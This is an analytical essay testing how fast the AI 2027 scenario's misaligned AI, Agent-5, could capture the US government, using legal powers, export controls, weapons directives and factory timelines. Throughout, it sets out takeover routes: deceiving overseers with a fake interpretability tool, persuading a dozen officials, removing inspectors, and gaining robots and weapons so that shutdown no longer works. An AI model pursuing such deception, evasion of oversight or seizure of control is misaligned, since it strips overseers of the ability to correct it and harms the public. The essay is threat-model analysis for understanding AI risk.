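The owners' consent is not the main obstacle to converting the factories. In the scenario, they are "falling over themselves" to work with OpenBrain, and a fraction of a percent of its shares would pay for the plants. A similar conversion has started in reality without a superhuman persuader. WardsAuto reports that Tesla is ending production of two car models and converting some of that capacity in California to make up to a million of its Optimus robots.

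### Five times faster than wartime

Kokotajlo and colleagues compare this buildup to carmakers' switch to making planes and tanks in the Second World War. They assume that superintelligences could manage the conversion about five times as fast, though they say they are very uncertain. An AI could tell every worker by phone which part to install where, while other copies tracked every delivery. They also cite a remark by Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that Elon Musk built one of the world's largest datacenters in about a tenth of the usual time. They take this with "a massive grain of salt", and would otherwise project even faster growth.

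Denain and Rivière provide figures for testing the assumption. Retooling an American car plant takes 6 to 10 months. During the war, American tank production grew by a factor of 4.47 a year and fighter production by a factor of 2.8. Going from 100,000 robots a month to a million would take about 18 months at the tank rate or 27 at the fighter rate. The table adds the retooling time to each figure, then divides the totals by five.

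| Growth after retooling | At the historical pace | Five times faster |
|---|---|---|
| As fast as wartime tanks | 24–28 months | 5–6 months |
| As fast as wartime fighters | 33–37 months | About 7 months |

If the factor of five is right, the race ending's date is plausible and the slowdown ending's date is slightly too early. If superintelligence brings no speed-up, a conversion that starts in early 2028 reaches a million robots a month between early 2030 and early 2031. That might delay the race ending's mid-2030 catastrophe by only a year or so.

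Wartime factories give AI 2027 some support. Ford started building its Willow Run bomber plant in the spring of 1941, finished the first bomber there in the autumn of 1942 and reached a rate of one an hour in 1944. Inexperienced workers and constant design changes caused much of the delay, and an AI that guided every worker could reduce both problems. But the American synthetic rubber industry took four years to grow from almost nothing, despite enormous government funding, because new industries have to wait for their own suppliers.

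The scarcest parts for humanoid robots are reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Denain and Rivière calculate that the world's current supply of reducers is enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, and that building a million a month would require 24 times as many reducers. They expect a surge in demand could raise reducer output 10 to 30 times by 2030. If most of the scenario's robots are humanoids, it needs a similar increase about two years earlier.

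Agent-5 could avoid part of this shortage by designing robots that need fewer reducers. The total also depends on what counts as a robot. Manufacturers already make about 33 million wheeled robots a year, mostly vacuum cleaners, and 16 million drones.

Denain and Rivière estimate that if demand surged at the end of 2027, the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. The scenario reaches a million a month, or 12 million a year, in 2028. Their estimate does not refute the scenario, because they assume that ordinary people run the factories and mostly leave out the help that robots could give in building more robots. But it does show how much AI management would have to add.

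*AI 2027* also supports its growth rates by noting that a car factory produces more than its own weight in cars each year, so a robot economy might double in under a year. This comparison is weak on its own because car factories buy their steel, chips and machine tools from other factories. To double, the robot economy has to make those inputs too or keep buying them from people.

### Turbines, transformers and an empty factory

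A converted car plant already has a power supply, but new factories and datacenters need more electricity. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie found in 2025 that buyers waited an average of 128 weeks for a large power transformer, which changes the voltage of a site's electricity. Some buyers of large gas turbines faced waits of five years or more. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that power plants completed in 2023 had typically requested a grid connection nearly five years before they started operating.

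AI could shorten part of the wait for a grid connection, because engineers spend some of that time studying how each new plant would affect the grid. Persuasion could get one project a turbine that another customer had reserved. Neither would increase this year's supply of turbines, though AI might help manufacturers expand. Solar panels and batteries are often quicker to install, so a planner in a hurry would probably use more of them.

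Builders can avoid these waits, as Musk's company xAI did with its datacenter in Memphis. xAI had it running in 122 days, and saved most of the time by moving into a former appliance factory and using mobile gas turbines while it waited for more power from the grid. Agent-5 could copy this approach many times, but the supply of empty factories and mobile turbines would eventually run out.

### Neighbors who do not want a datacenter

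Datacenters also need the consent of people who live nearby, many of whom worry about electricity bills, water and noise. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition, counted $98 billion of American projects that opponents helped block or delay between late March and June 2025.

In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of a planned datacenter called Project Blue. Annexation would have given the datacenter city water. The developer kept the site, switched to a cooling system that used less water and continued under the county's rules, which did not require the council's approval. In December the state's utility regulators approved the project's electricity contract.

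A developer can also look for another town, because a datacenter needs only one suitable place to agree, whereas the Oakland program needed all 70 of its approvals. If each community has a 30% chance of saying yes and decides independently, a developer who asks ten of them has a 97% chance that at least one will accept. A superhuman persuader would raise those odds further, and could offer each town the mix of jobs, tax revenue and cheaper power most likely to win it over.

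How much time faster persuasion saves depends on when the developer orders the equipment. Suppose a town takes a year to win over and a transformer takes two and a half years to arrive. A developer who waits for the town's approval before ordering needs three and a half years, so an AI that persuaded the town in a day would save almost a year. A developer who orders the transformer on the first day needs two and a half years however quickly the town agrees.

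## Legal powers that skip the slow steps

Comment periods, environmental reviews and purchasing rules exist because a law requires them, and laws often let someone waive the requirement. That power often belongs to one official or a handful of them, so an AI that persuades those few people can remove delays that had nothing to do with disagreement. This is the best reply to the structural objection, but it doesn't apply to physical delays such as the two and a half years it may take to get a transformer, which no official can waive.

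How far the reply goes depends on the exceptions, which Congress wrote for particular purposes. Five American powers matter most here.

| Power | Who decides | When it takes effect | What it cannot do | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National emergency | The President | The same day | Create a power that no statute contains | After a year unless the President renews it; he or Congress can end it sooner |
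| Defense Production Act | The President, or officials acting for him | When a company receives an order | Control wages or prices without Congress | When the company fills the order or the government withdraws it; most of the act lapses unless Congress renews it |
| Export controls | The Commerce Department | When a company receives a letter | Recall software that anyone can already download | When the department lifts them |
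| Contract change | The agency and the company | When both sign | Bind anyone else, or spend money Congress has not provided | When the contract expires, the parties change it again or the agency cancels it |
| Border-barrier waiver | The Secretary of Homeland Security | On publication in the *Federal Register* | Set aside the Constitution, or help any project except border barriers and roads | No fixed end |

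### What an emergency declaration unlocks

Declaring an emergency lets the President use powers that other statutes grant only in emergencies, but he has to name the ones he is using. One of them allows the Defense Secretary to build military projects "without regard to any other provision of law" if the emergency requires the armed forces. The Secretary can use only money that Congress has already set aside for military construction. A robot factory on an army base might qualify if it supported the troops.

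President Trump used this power in 2019, after Congress gave him about $1.4 billion for a border wall, a quarter of what he wanted. He declared an emergency on February 15, but the Pentagon took until September to decide which of its own projects would lose $3.6 billion to the wall. Congress voted twice that year to end the emergency, and Trump vetoed both resolutions. The emergency lasted until President Biden ended it on his first day in office, in January 2021.

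A president can therefore declare an emergency alone, but ending it against his wishes takes 290 representatives and 67 senators. The yearly renewal is a weak check, because presidents have kept the emergency over Iran going since 1979. Courts are a stronger check, since the Supreme Court's tariff ruling shows that declaring an emergency does not give a president more power than the statute allows.

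### Moving to the front of the line

The Defense Production Act could shorten the wait for the transformer, because it lets the government require a manufacturer to fill a priority order before others. A company normally has at most 15 working days to accept or reject such an order. The act does not increase the supply of transformers, so other customers wait longer, but it protects the manufacturer from lawsuits over those delays.

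In March 2020 Trump used the Defense Production Act to order General Motors to make ventilators, a legal step that took a day. The company had already started work with a partner, but manufacturing and delivering 30,000 ventilators still took five months, until the end of August.

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the President uses the same act to raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%, on the condition that the heads of the rival companies don't sue.

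A quick government seizure may not last if the owners sue. On April 8, 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the government to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Defense Production Act contained a procedure for taking property, but the government considered it "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming", and Truman relied on his general powers as President instead. The owners sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against him 55 days after the order. The companies got their mills back.

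Even if a chief executive consents, shareholders could sue the directors for handing over the company's most valuable equipment for a token payment. But such a suit would probably be about money, and OpenBrain would have been using the computers for months before a court decided it. The scenario's assumption is reasonable if the executives agree, and persuasion could help to get that agreement.

Contract changes attract the least attention of these powers. A company that loses a federal contract can often protest to GAO, and the protest usually holds up the new contract for up to 100 days. Competitors normally cannot protest an amendment that stays within the scope of an existing contract. Creating the Oversight Committee through a contract change is therefore one of the more realistic steps in the scenario, though it works only if the company agrees. When Anthropic refused the new terms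 the Pentagon wanted in early 2026, the department had to use a different power, the supply chain designation.

### Waiving every law in the way

The border-barrier waiver comes closest to what the scenario's special economic zones need. The REAL ID Act of 2005 lets the Secretary of Homeland Security waive "all legal requirements" that would slow construction of barriers and roads at the border. People can challenge a waiver only on constitutional grounds and within 60 days, and only the Supreme Court can hear an appeal.

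In October 2023 Alejandro Mayorkas, Biden's Secretary of Homeland Security, used his power to waive 26 federal laws, including the Clean Air Act and the Endangered Species Act, for a stretch of barrier in Starr County, Texas. Biden had promised during his campaign not to build another foot of wall, so even a reluctant administration can find such a waiver convenient. The Constitution still required the government to pay the owners of any private land it took.

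Other waivers cover much less. Under the Clean Air Act, the President can exempt a plant from limits on toxic air pollutants for up to two years at a time, if the technology to meet them is unavailable and the exemption serves national security. In March 2025 the EPA gave companies an email address for requesting these exemptions, and in April Trump exempted dozens of coal plants. An adviser like Agent-5 could search federal law for every such exemption and draft the paperwork overnight. But no general federal law lets a President suspend ordinary regulation throughout a zone, and state laws on land use, water and workplaces would mostly still apply. Congress would probably have to pass a law similar to the REAL ID Act, but covering factories, to create a zone as free of red tape as those in the scenario.

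South Korea is planning a law of roughly this kind. The Korea Times' *Lee urges earliest possible implementation of AI-related investment projects* reports that the government wants special zones for chip factories, AI datacenters and robotics, with faster permits and environmental reviews. Samsung and SK hynix have pledged 800 trillion won, about $565 billion, for the chip factories alone. President Lee Jae Myung told officials to "move with the speed of lightning" and to carry out all the administrative steps at the same time.

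The key decision-makers all seem to want these projects, but the government still needs a special law to skip the usual steps, and it plans to ask the legislature for one. Lee's party has a majority there, so the vote may not take long. Such a law would be very valuable to a persuader, because winning one vote would replace hundreds of later arguments over permits. The physical work would remain, because a military airport occupies the site of the chip factories, and moving its functions elsewhere will take until 2028.

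In *AI 2027*, China's leader creates a Centralized Development Zone at the world's largest nuclear power plant in mid-2026, and the story mentions no new law authorizing it. Merging the country's best AI researchers into a single group still takes about a year.

### Two models withdrawn in an evening

The US government used one of these powers against an AI company on June 12, 2026. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an order to block access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees and those living in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company would have to disable both models for every customer. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.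 According to the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, both models were off worldwide by midnight, less than seven hours after the order arrived.

Fable 5 was available to the public. Mythos 5 was the same model with some safeguards removed, and only selected customers could use it. The government feared that a *jailbreak*, a trick for getting around a model's safeguards, would give anyone access to Fable's hacking skills. Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details. It also said the jailbreak it had seen exposed only minor, known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

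Officials first tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. When that failed, they used an order to get the pause. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026) reports that the order came with a threat of criminal charges. The administration blamed Anthropic. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a senior official who thought the company had handled the concerns badly and damaged the government's trust.

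Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and also sells its own AI, may have prompted the decision. Its researchers had found the jailbreak, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported that its chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. According to S&P Global, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, would neither confirm nor deny this to Congress. He said the order rested on the department's own view of the risks, not on a phone call. If the Journal's report is right, a warning from a well-placed person helped to set off a drastic government action with no vote, hearing or comment period, and Agent-5 could deliver similar warnings every day.

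The department could act this fast because it used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a license for a particular export. Kessler said these letters follow a different process from licenses and did not need review by other departments. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also exempts export controls from the comment period and most of the court review that apply to ordinary regulations. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the letter as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

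The legal basis was shaky. The Harvard Law Review points out that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in a few countries, such as Russia and China, although the order covered foreigners from everywhere. Anthropic also had a plausible argument that the rules exempt software already in wide circulation. But it complied and negotiated, and the government lifted the controls before any court ruled on either question.

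In late June the department let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic added safeguards and, according to DW, agreed to look for security risks and cooperate with the government. Both models returned on July 1, after 19 days. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the outcome a fragile truce.

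This case weakens the argument that veto points make it hard to restrain AI companies. The Commerce Secretary could withdraw the country's most advanced public models with one letter, whereas a ban on superintelligence needs at least 279 people to agree. In the scenario's October 2027, officials alarmed by the leaked memo would have had the same power, and could have cut off OpenBrain's foreign researchers from Agent-4 in an evening.

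But a letter like this would not have stopped Agent-4. OpenBrain uses Agent-4 inside the company, so there are no customers to cut off, and OpenBrain's American staff could have kept working with it. Export controls also cannot bring back a model whose weights, the numbers that make it work, are already public. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) notes that developers lose control once they publish the weights.

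### A voluntary framework that companies hesitate to refuse

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, Trump had signed an executive order that seemed to take a gentler approach. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design a "voluntary framework" within 60 days. The framework would let developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models it covered. The order also stated that this part of it did not authorize any mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement.

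At first, commentators accepted that the framework was voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that it could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part. Just Security argued that the President could not lawfully have required permits without a statute authorizing them, and that courts would immediately obstruct any attempt.

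That prediction did not account for how companies would behave. On June 26 OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, to only a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. OpenAI had waited 12 days for permission that no published rule required, so a court had nothing to strike down.

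The government finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for Lawfare, Conner (2026) argues that the result is licensing in practice. He notes that outsiders still do not know which models the framework covers, who can see it, or whether participating companies may share their models with foreign governments. In a longer piece for the Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he argues that no single step created a licensing system, but that the steps together amount to one because every developer has now seen what happened to Anthropic.

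The Center for American Progress is a left-leaning think tank and a frequent critic of Trump, but people with other politics drew the same conclusion. *What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, also describes an involuntary approval system, and its writer says he predicted this when Trump signed the order. Conner's reading fits the two releases he discusses, but it is less clear how the government would treat a company that refused, because OpenAI cooperated.

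Under a licensing statute, companies would at least know what standard they had to meet, how long a decision could take and where to appeal. Conner wants Congress to write one that includes a power to restrict models temporarily, along with disclosure, court review and a way for Congress to overrule the President. He warns that under the current system an administration could secretly give one party early access to a new model before an election.

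An AI that wanted to influence policy would find it easier under the present arrangement than under a statute. It would need to persuade only the few officials who apply the framework, and critics could not point to a published rule that an official had broken. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, announced a lawsuit by the nonprofit Protect Democracy to enforce its request for information about the framework. If the suit takes as long as ordinary litigation, the companies could release several more generations of models before it ends.

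### What skipping steps costs

Emergency powers put a policy into effect sooner, but often make it less likely to last. A court can cancel it, as happened with the tariffs, which the government then had to refund. A new President can also reverse it alone. On the day he took office, Biden ended the emergency and stopped work on the border wall, and the government then had to pay contractors for work they would not finish. Trump's second administration started building again four years later.

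Businesses also lose money when the rules change suddenly. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every internal tool that called Fable 5 or Mythos 5, because those tools might stop working. Customers who have been through this may avoid building anything important on a single company's model, which would be a problem for an AI whose plan depends on the whole economy coming to rely on it.

The most serious drawback for Agent-5 might be the attention these powers attract. Anthropic's customers around the world noticed within hours when the models disappeared, and the company published its objections that evening. An emergency proclamation also has to appear in the *Federal Register*, where any opponent can read it. Agent-5 cares much more about reliability than speed, so it would probably prefer contract amendments and private advice, and save the dramatic powers for a time when people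 were already frightened of China.

Officials can also resist by asking for orders in writing, raising objections, leaking documents or resigning. How much delay this causes depends on whether the President is willing to replace them, as he was in 2025.

### The agency closures of 2025

All the powers above come from laws and have legal limits. An executive who ignores those limits can move faster. The closure of the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which ran most American foreign aid, is close to a test case. Congress had established USAID by statute, and recent spending laws required the administration to consult Congress before reorganizing it. The administration maintained that its actions were legal.

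On January 20, 2025, Trump froze new foreign aid for 90 days. Two weeks later, staff at the U.S. Agency for International Development (USAID) found their headquarters closed. The administration put two security officials on leave after they refused to let employees of Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency into restricted areas. On March 10, seven weeks after the inauguration, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that he had canceled 83% of USAID's programs. On July 1, the State Department took over what was left.

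Courts intervened quickly but achieved little. On March 5 the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to leave in place an order that the government pay aid groups for work they had already done. On March 18 a judge in Maryland found that Musk's team had probably violated the Constitution in dismantling USAID, but an appeals court paused his order ten days later. In July Congress gave a kind of consent by canceling about $8 billion in foreign aid at Trump's request, when most of the programs that money had paid for were already gone.

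The closure of USAID is strong evidence that procedure alone does not protect an institution. The people who wanted it closed controlled the payments, the buildings and the email accounts, so the steps that Congress had prescribed delayed them very little, and they did not need a superhuman persuader.

The administration did not succeed everywhere. In April 2025 it tried to dismiss about 1,500 of the roughly 1,700 employees of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. A judge suspended the dismissals the next day, before most of them had taken effect, and court orders kept the staff in place for the rest of the year. The outcome differed from USAID's largely because of timing, since judges could preserve a working agency more easily than they could rebuild one. The Education Department lost about half its staff but still exists, because only Congress can abolish it.

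Closing an agency is also much easier than building something. To shut down USAID, the administration mainly had to stop paying people and lock the doors. To build a zone full of robot factories, it would need money from Congress, land, electricity and suppliers. A bank that lends billions for a factory will want to know whether the factory's permits would survive a lawsuit or a new President. If the government had ignored the law, the bank's lawyers would advise against the loan.

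Within weeks, the government could dismiss inspectors or close an office that tests AI models, long before a court gave its final ruling. An executive willing to ignore procedure could therefore help Agent-5 most by removing the people who might restrain it.

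## The stages of capture in AI 2027, tested one by one

The race ending of *AI 2027* requires some acts that a government can complete in weeks, such as closing an office, and others that take years, such as building an industry. Eight political steps lead from the leaked memo to the takeover. The scenario names a legal instrument only for the Oversight Committee, so for the other steps the table gives the easiest one that American law seems to offer. The table also gives the smallest number of people whose consent would be enough, and the shortest lawful time if they all consent at once and AI does the paperwork instantly.

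| Step | Legal act | Fewest people who must agree | Shortest lawful time | Physical minimum | Does persuasion speed it up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight Committee and its vote (October 2027) | Contract change, then a vote | Two signers, then six of ten members | Same day | None | Yes |
| Wider autonomy for Agent-5 (November 2027) | Committee decision | Six members, plus the President for cyberattacks | Same day | None | Yes |
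| Access for leaders (December 2027) | Purchase, plus security approval for secret work | One official in each office | Same day | Weeks, for secure computers | Yes |
| Public release (2028) | Company decision | The committee and a few officials | Same day, or up to 30 days under the voluntary framework | Enough computers to serve the public | Yes |
| Weapons without a human in the loop (2028) | Approval under Pentagon policy, or a waiver | Two with a waiver, four without | Same day, apart from testing | Months for small drones, years for large weapons | Partly |
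| Economic zones (2028) | Act of Congress | 279 | About a day | About six months at the scenario's pace, two years or more at a wartime pace | Partly |
| Deal with China and new chips (2029) | Promise, act of Congress or treaty | The President alone, 279, or 68 | Same day for a promise, about a day for the others | Perhaps a year, for the chips | Partly |
| Expansion into human areas (2030) | Laws and land purchases in many countries | A majority in each legislature | Days in each country | Months of construction | Hardly at all |

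### A contract, six votes and a dollar

A Pentagon contracting officer and an OpenBrain executive could set up the Oversight Committee in an afternoon. Its government members might need permission to help run a private company, because a federal conflict-of-interest law bars officials from working on matters that affect the finances of an organization they help to direct. The official who appointed them can waive this restriction in writing.

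No superhuman persuader takes part in the 6–4 vote. Agent-5 does not exist yet, and the winning arguments come from executives and less worried researchers. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and suggests a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and closer monitoring while OpenBrain continues at almost full speed. If two of the six had changed sides, the committee would have voted 6–4 to stop. Ordinary office politics therefore decides the most important question in the race ending, and the vote would go the same way if AI persuasion turned out to be useless.

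Agent-5 persuades the committee in November. According to a note in *AI 2027*, it builds a fake tool for reading an AI's thoughts, which gives accurate results in every test but falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless. No federal law requires an outsider to check such a tool before the committee relies on it. A California law requires large developers to summarize for the state, normally every three months, the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of AI. But Agent-5 might already be advising the cabinet by the time the next summary was due, and the state could not veto anything in the summary.

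Giving officials access in December is almost as simple. OpenBrain could not give expensive accounts to members of Congress, because the gift rules of both chambers generally forbid gifts from companies that employ lobbyists. A government contract at a token price, like the $1 deals of 2025, would solve that. For secret work, an official must accept the risks of each system in writing, but no waiting period applies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, already tells national security agencies to give their staff the most advanced models "without delay".

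The same memorandum requires agencies to prevent companies from disabling or substantially changing an AI system that the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects soldiers from losing a system because its supplier changes its mind. But if OpenBrain's researchers found proof that Agent-5 could not be trusted and wanted to shut down the military's copies, they would need permission from officials who had been talking to Agent-5 for hours every day.

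### A true safety case

OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public in 2028 after a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe, shows that Agent-5 would always refuse malicious requests. According to a note, this safety case is true, so an honest and competent reviewer would accept it. But it covers only misuse by other people, so Agent-5 could pass every test of whether it would help a terrorist while making plans of its own.

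No federal law requires a license for the release. The voluntary framework could add up to 30 days, and the Commerce Department could block the model with a letter, as it did with Anthropic's in June 2026. Both depend on officials wanting to use them. A month's delay would also do little to stop the capture of the government, because the officials who matter have had Agent-5 since December.

### Weapons that choose their own targets

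In the scenario's 2028, American commanders overcome their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop. They would mainly have to satisfy Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can pick and attack targets without further human input. The directive permits such weapons, but three senior officials normally have to approve each one before formal development and three before the military fields it. Two officials take part in both reviews, so only four people have to agree.

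In cases of urgent military need, any one of those four can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the reviews, so two people are enough to waive them. The deputy secretary could also rewrite the rule. Ashton Carter issued the original version as deputy secretary in 2012, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes, and Kathleen Hicks approved the 2023 version while holding the same post.

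The waiver does not cover the directive's separate requirement for realistic testing, including a search for unexpected behavior. The directive also calls for technology that the relevant staff can audit and explain. Agent-5 would struggle to meet that standard, because by November 2027 people can still read all of OpenBrain's code but no longer understand it. A strict official could reject Agent-5 for that reason, but one who believed that China was about to field terrifying weapons would more likely change the directive.

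In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official says that the directive keeps a human operator in the loop. But the 2023 text requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a commander might satisfy by deciding when to launch a swarm. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that he saw the 2023 revision as a green light for commanders and project managers because it gave them a procedure they could follow.

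Some of the weapons in *AI 2027* would not need the senior review. The directive exempts cyber weapons and unarmed drones, so an undersea drone that only followed Chinese submarines would not need review unless it were armed. It also exempts interceptors that defend a staffed base against incoming missiles, if an operator supervises them. The insect-sized drones that poison soldiers would break two laws that the deputy secretary cannot waive. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United States and China have both joined, bans poison as a weapon, and a federal statute makes its use a crime.

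Agent-5 might gain more power by directing a battle than by flying a drone. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that people still read the directive as a rule about drones and munitions, although software increasingly picks the targets and assigns the weapons. CSIS wants the Pentagon to treat that software as a weapon in its own right. If the directive covers only drones and munitions, Agent-5 could run most of a battle without a senior review. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* favors updating the definitions rather than replacing them.

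CSIS also describes a practical obstacle, which is that the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps each build their own command software. After years of plans to connect everything, the Army held an event in May 2026 where companies tried to make their systems work together. Agent-5 could write the missing software quickly, but each service would still have to accept a single system run by somebody else, and a good persuader could help resolve that disagreement.

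All of these rules are changing. The June memorandum required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. Senator Ruben Gallego then wrote to ask the Pentagon how it would protect American troops, allied forces and civilians in host countries if it revised the directive in a hurry. In the same month, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defense bill that would write the existing review into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the bill would also require a way for people to intervene or shut a system down, and bar AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Liang considered the bill's chances uncertain, partly because the House version left more to the Pentagon.

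If that bill became law, removing the review would require 279 people to agree instead of one, unless the statute included a waiver. Congress could therefore add a real veto point before anything like Agent-5 exists, and it would have to do so before most of its members rely on Agent-5 to help them read bills.

The Pentagon may also not wait for Congress. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's drone programs together. Creating such a command takes a statute, yet its planners want it to start operating by October 1, 2027. Their answer, quoted in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), is that the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not act. Without a statute, the command might lack some of its powers but still start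 work on time.

### What a zone would have to escape

The Pentagon sets most weapons policy itself, but an economic zone with no red tape needs exemptions from laws that Congress and the states have passed. Officials can already waive some of these laws.

| Law | What it controls | Who can lift it without a new statute | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act | Pollution from factories and power plants | The President, for federal facilities | A year at a time, and not for every standard |
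| Endangered Species Act | Federal projects that threaten protected species | The Defense Secretary, by finding that national security requires it | Covers a particular project |
| Occupational Safety and Health Act | Dangers to workers | The Labor Secretary, to avoid serious harm to national defense | Six months, unless workers get notice and a chance for a hearing |
| State and local rules | Land use, buildings, water and electricity | The state or local government | A separate decision in each place |
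| Fifth Amendment | Seizure of private property | Nobody | The government has to pay |

Building on military bases would partly avoid state law. Where a state has given the federal government full authority over the land, laws the state passes afterwards generally do not apply there unless Congress allows it. The first factories could go on such bases, but the scenario's zones attract trillions of dollars and large numbers of displaced workers, so they would soon need much more land.

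A single act of Congress could remove the remaining state-level obstacles, because a valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws. Governors would lose their veto, and Agent-5 would have to win over 279 people instead of thousands of officials in 50 states. The Senate's 99–1 vote in 2025 against a ban on state AI laws suggests that this would be hard. But Agent-5 would have more to offer than that ban's supporters had, because the zones bring very high wages and Congress has to decide where to put them. If Agent-5 knew what every member wanted, it could place a zone in the district of each wavering representative, much as defense companies spread their suppliers across the country.

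With the country frightened of China, Congress might pass the zone law in weeks, but even a longer debate might not delay the first robots. A car factory converting to robot production already has its buildings, its power supply and many of its permits, so its owners could start the conversion before Congress voted. The law would become urgent only when Agent-5 needed new factories on new land. Until then, machine tools and gears would limit how fast robots could be built, so persuading Congress a month sooner would not bring the first million robots forward by a month.

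### Treaty, statute or promise

The 2029 deal to end the arms buildup and switch to Consensus-1 would need the votes of 67 senators if the President submitted it as a treaty and all 100 voted. The Senate approved the New START nuclear treaty with Russia 71–26 in December 2010, eight and a half months after it was signed in April. Nearly all of that time went to disagreement, hearings and waiting for a place on the Senate's schedule, so a superhuman persuader might reduce it to days.

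Presidents make most international agreements without a treaty vote, but the law is stricter about weapons. The Arms Control and Disarmament Act bars the government from committing to limit its armed forces in a militarily significant way, except by treaty or with a new act of Congress. President Nixon signed an agreement on nuclear missiles with the Soviet Union in May 1972, and Congress passed an act approving it that September. A President could argue that the Constitution lets him make such an agreement alone, but opponents would have a good case against him.

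He could avoid the dispute by making a promise that was not legally binding, as President Obama did in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. President Trump abandoned that deal in 2018. The risk of a successor doing this is usually a serious weakness, but it would matter little to Agent-5, because the promise has to last only until Consensus-1 has replaced the old systems. After that, a new President could withdraw from the agreement but could not easily bring back the old AI.

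Replacing the chips would take longer than signing the deal. In the scenario, America replaces all of its chips that run Agent-5, and the two AIs design the new hardware together. Making an advanced chip takes months, even in a factory with no other orders. If the world's stock of AI chips would normally double in 2029, replacing every old chip would use about a year of output, because that year's production would equal the stock at the start of the year. Better factories could shorten this, as could keeping most of the old chips and changing only the software.

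The 2023 weapons directive would also cause a delay, because a weapon whose algorithms change substantially needs new approvals. Replacing Agent-5 with Consensus-1 could require the same four officials to reapprove much of the American arsenal. They would probably sign, or the deputy secretary would waive the review again.

### Permission in 2030

By early 2030 the robot economy has filled the zones and large parts of the ocean, and Consensus-1 asks for land where people live. The American government can take private land for a public use if a statute authorizes the project and the owner gets fair payment. Under a 1931 law, the government can become the owner as soon as it files a declaration in court and deposits the estimated price. Other countries have their own procedures, and any of those countries could refuse.

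A refusal would hold only if Consensus-1 respected it. Everyone in the story knows by then that the AIs could overpower humanity, so permission makes the expansion calmer but not much faster. The years of persuasion still matter, since AI 2027 concedes that the pollution would have caused resistance earlier. But in 2030 the pace depends on how fast robots can build.

### Influence in 2027, factories in 2029

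Everything Agent-5 needs in 2027 could come from about a dozen people: the majority on the committee, the President, a few senior officials and whoever signs the contracts. None of it requires a legal waiting period, an act of Congress, a new regulation or a judge's approval. The structural objection therefore fails for the months when, according to *AI 2027*, humans probably lose control.

The argument that delays would slow the capture holds up much better from 2028 onward. The special economic zones need a statute, the weapons need factories, and zones in other countries need the consent of foreign governments, some of which were demanding a pause in October 2027. Agent-5 can start with the most willing countries, so a few refusals would not stop it. But if production grew only as fast as it did in wartime factories, the zones would reach a million robots a month roughly one to two years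 later than in the scenario. Most of that delay comes from construction, and the law adds little unless Congress refuses to pass the statute.

Whether the later dates matter depends on what it means to lose control in December 2027. People can still turn Agent-5 off at that point, and in August the government and OpenBrain had agreed on an emergency shutdown system for datacenters where anything suspicious came to light. But by December people no longer want to shut it down. Policy capture means *lasting* control, which an adviser does not yet have if its users can still switch it off. Robots and weapons would give Agent-5 lasting control, because it could then survive even if people changed their minds.

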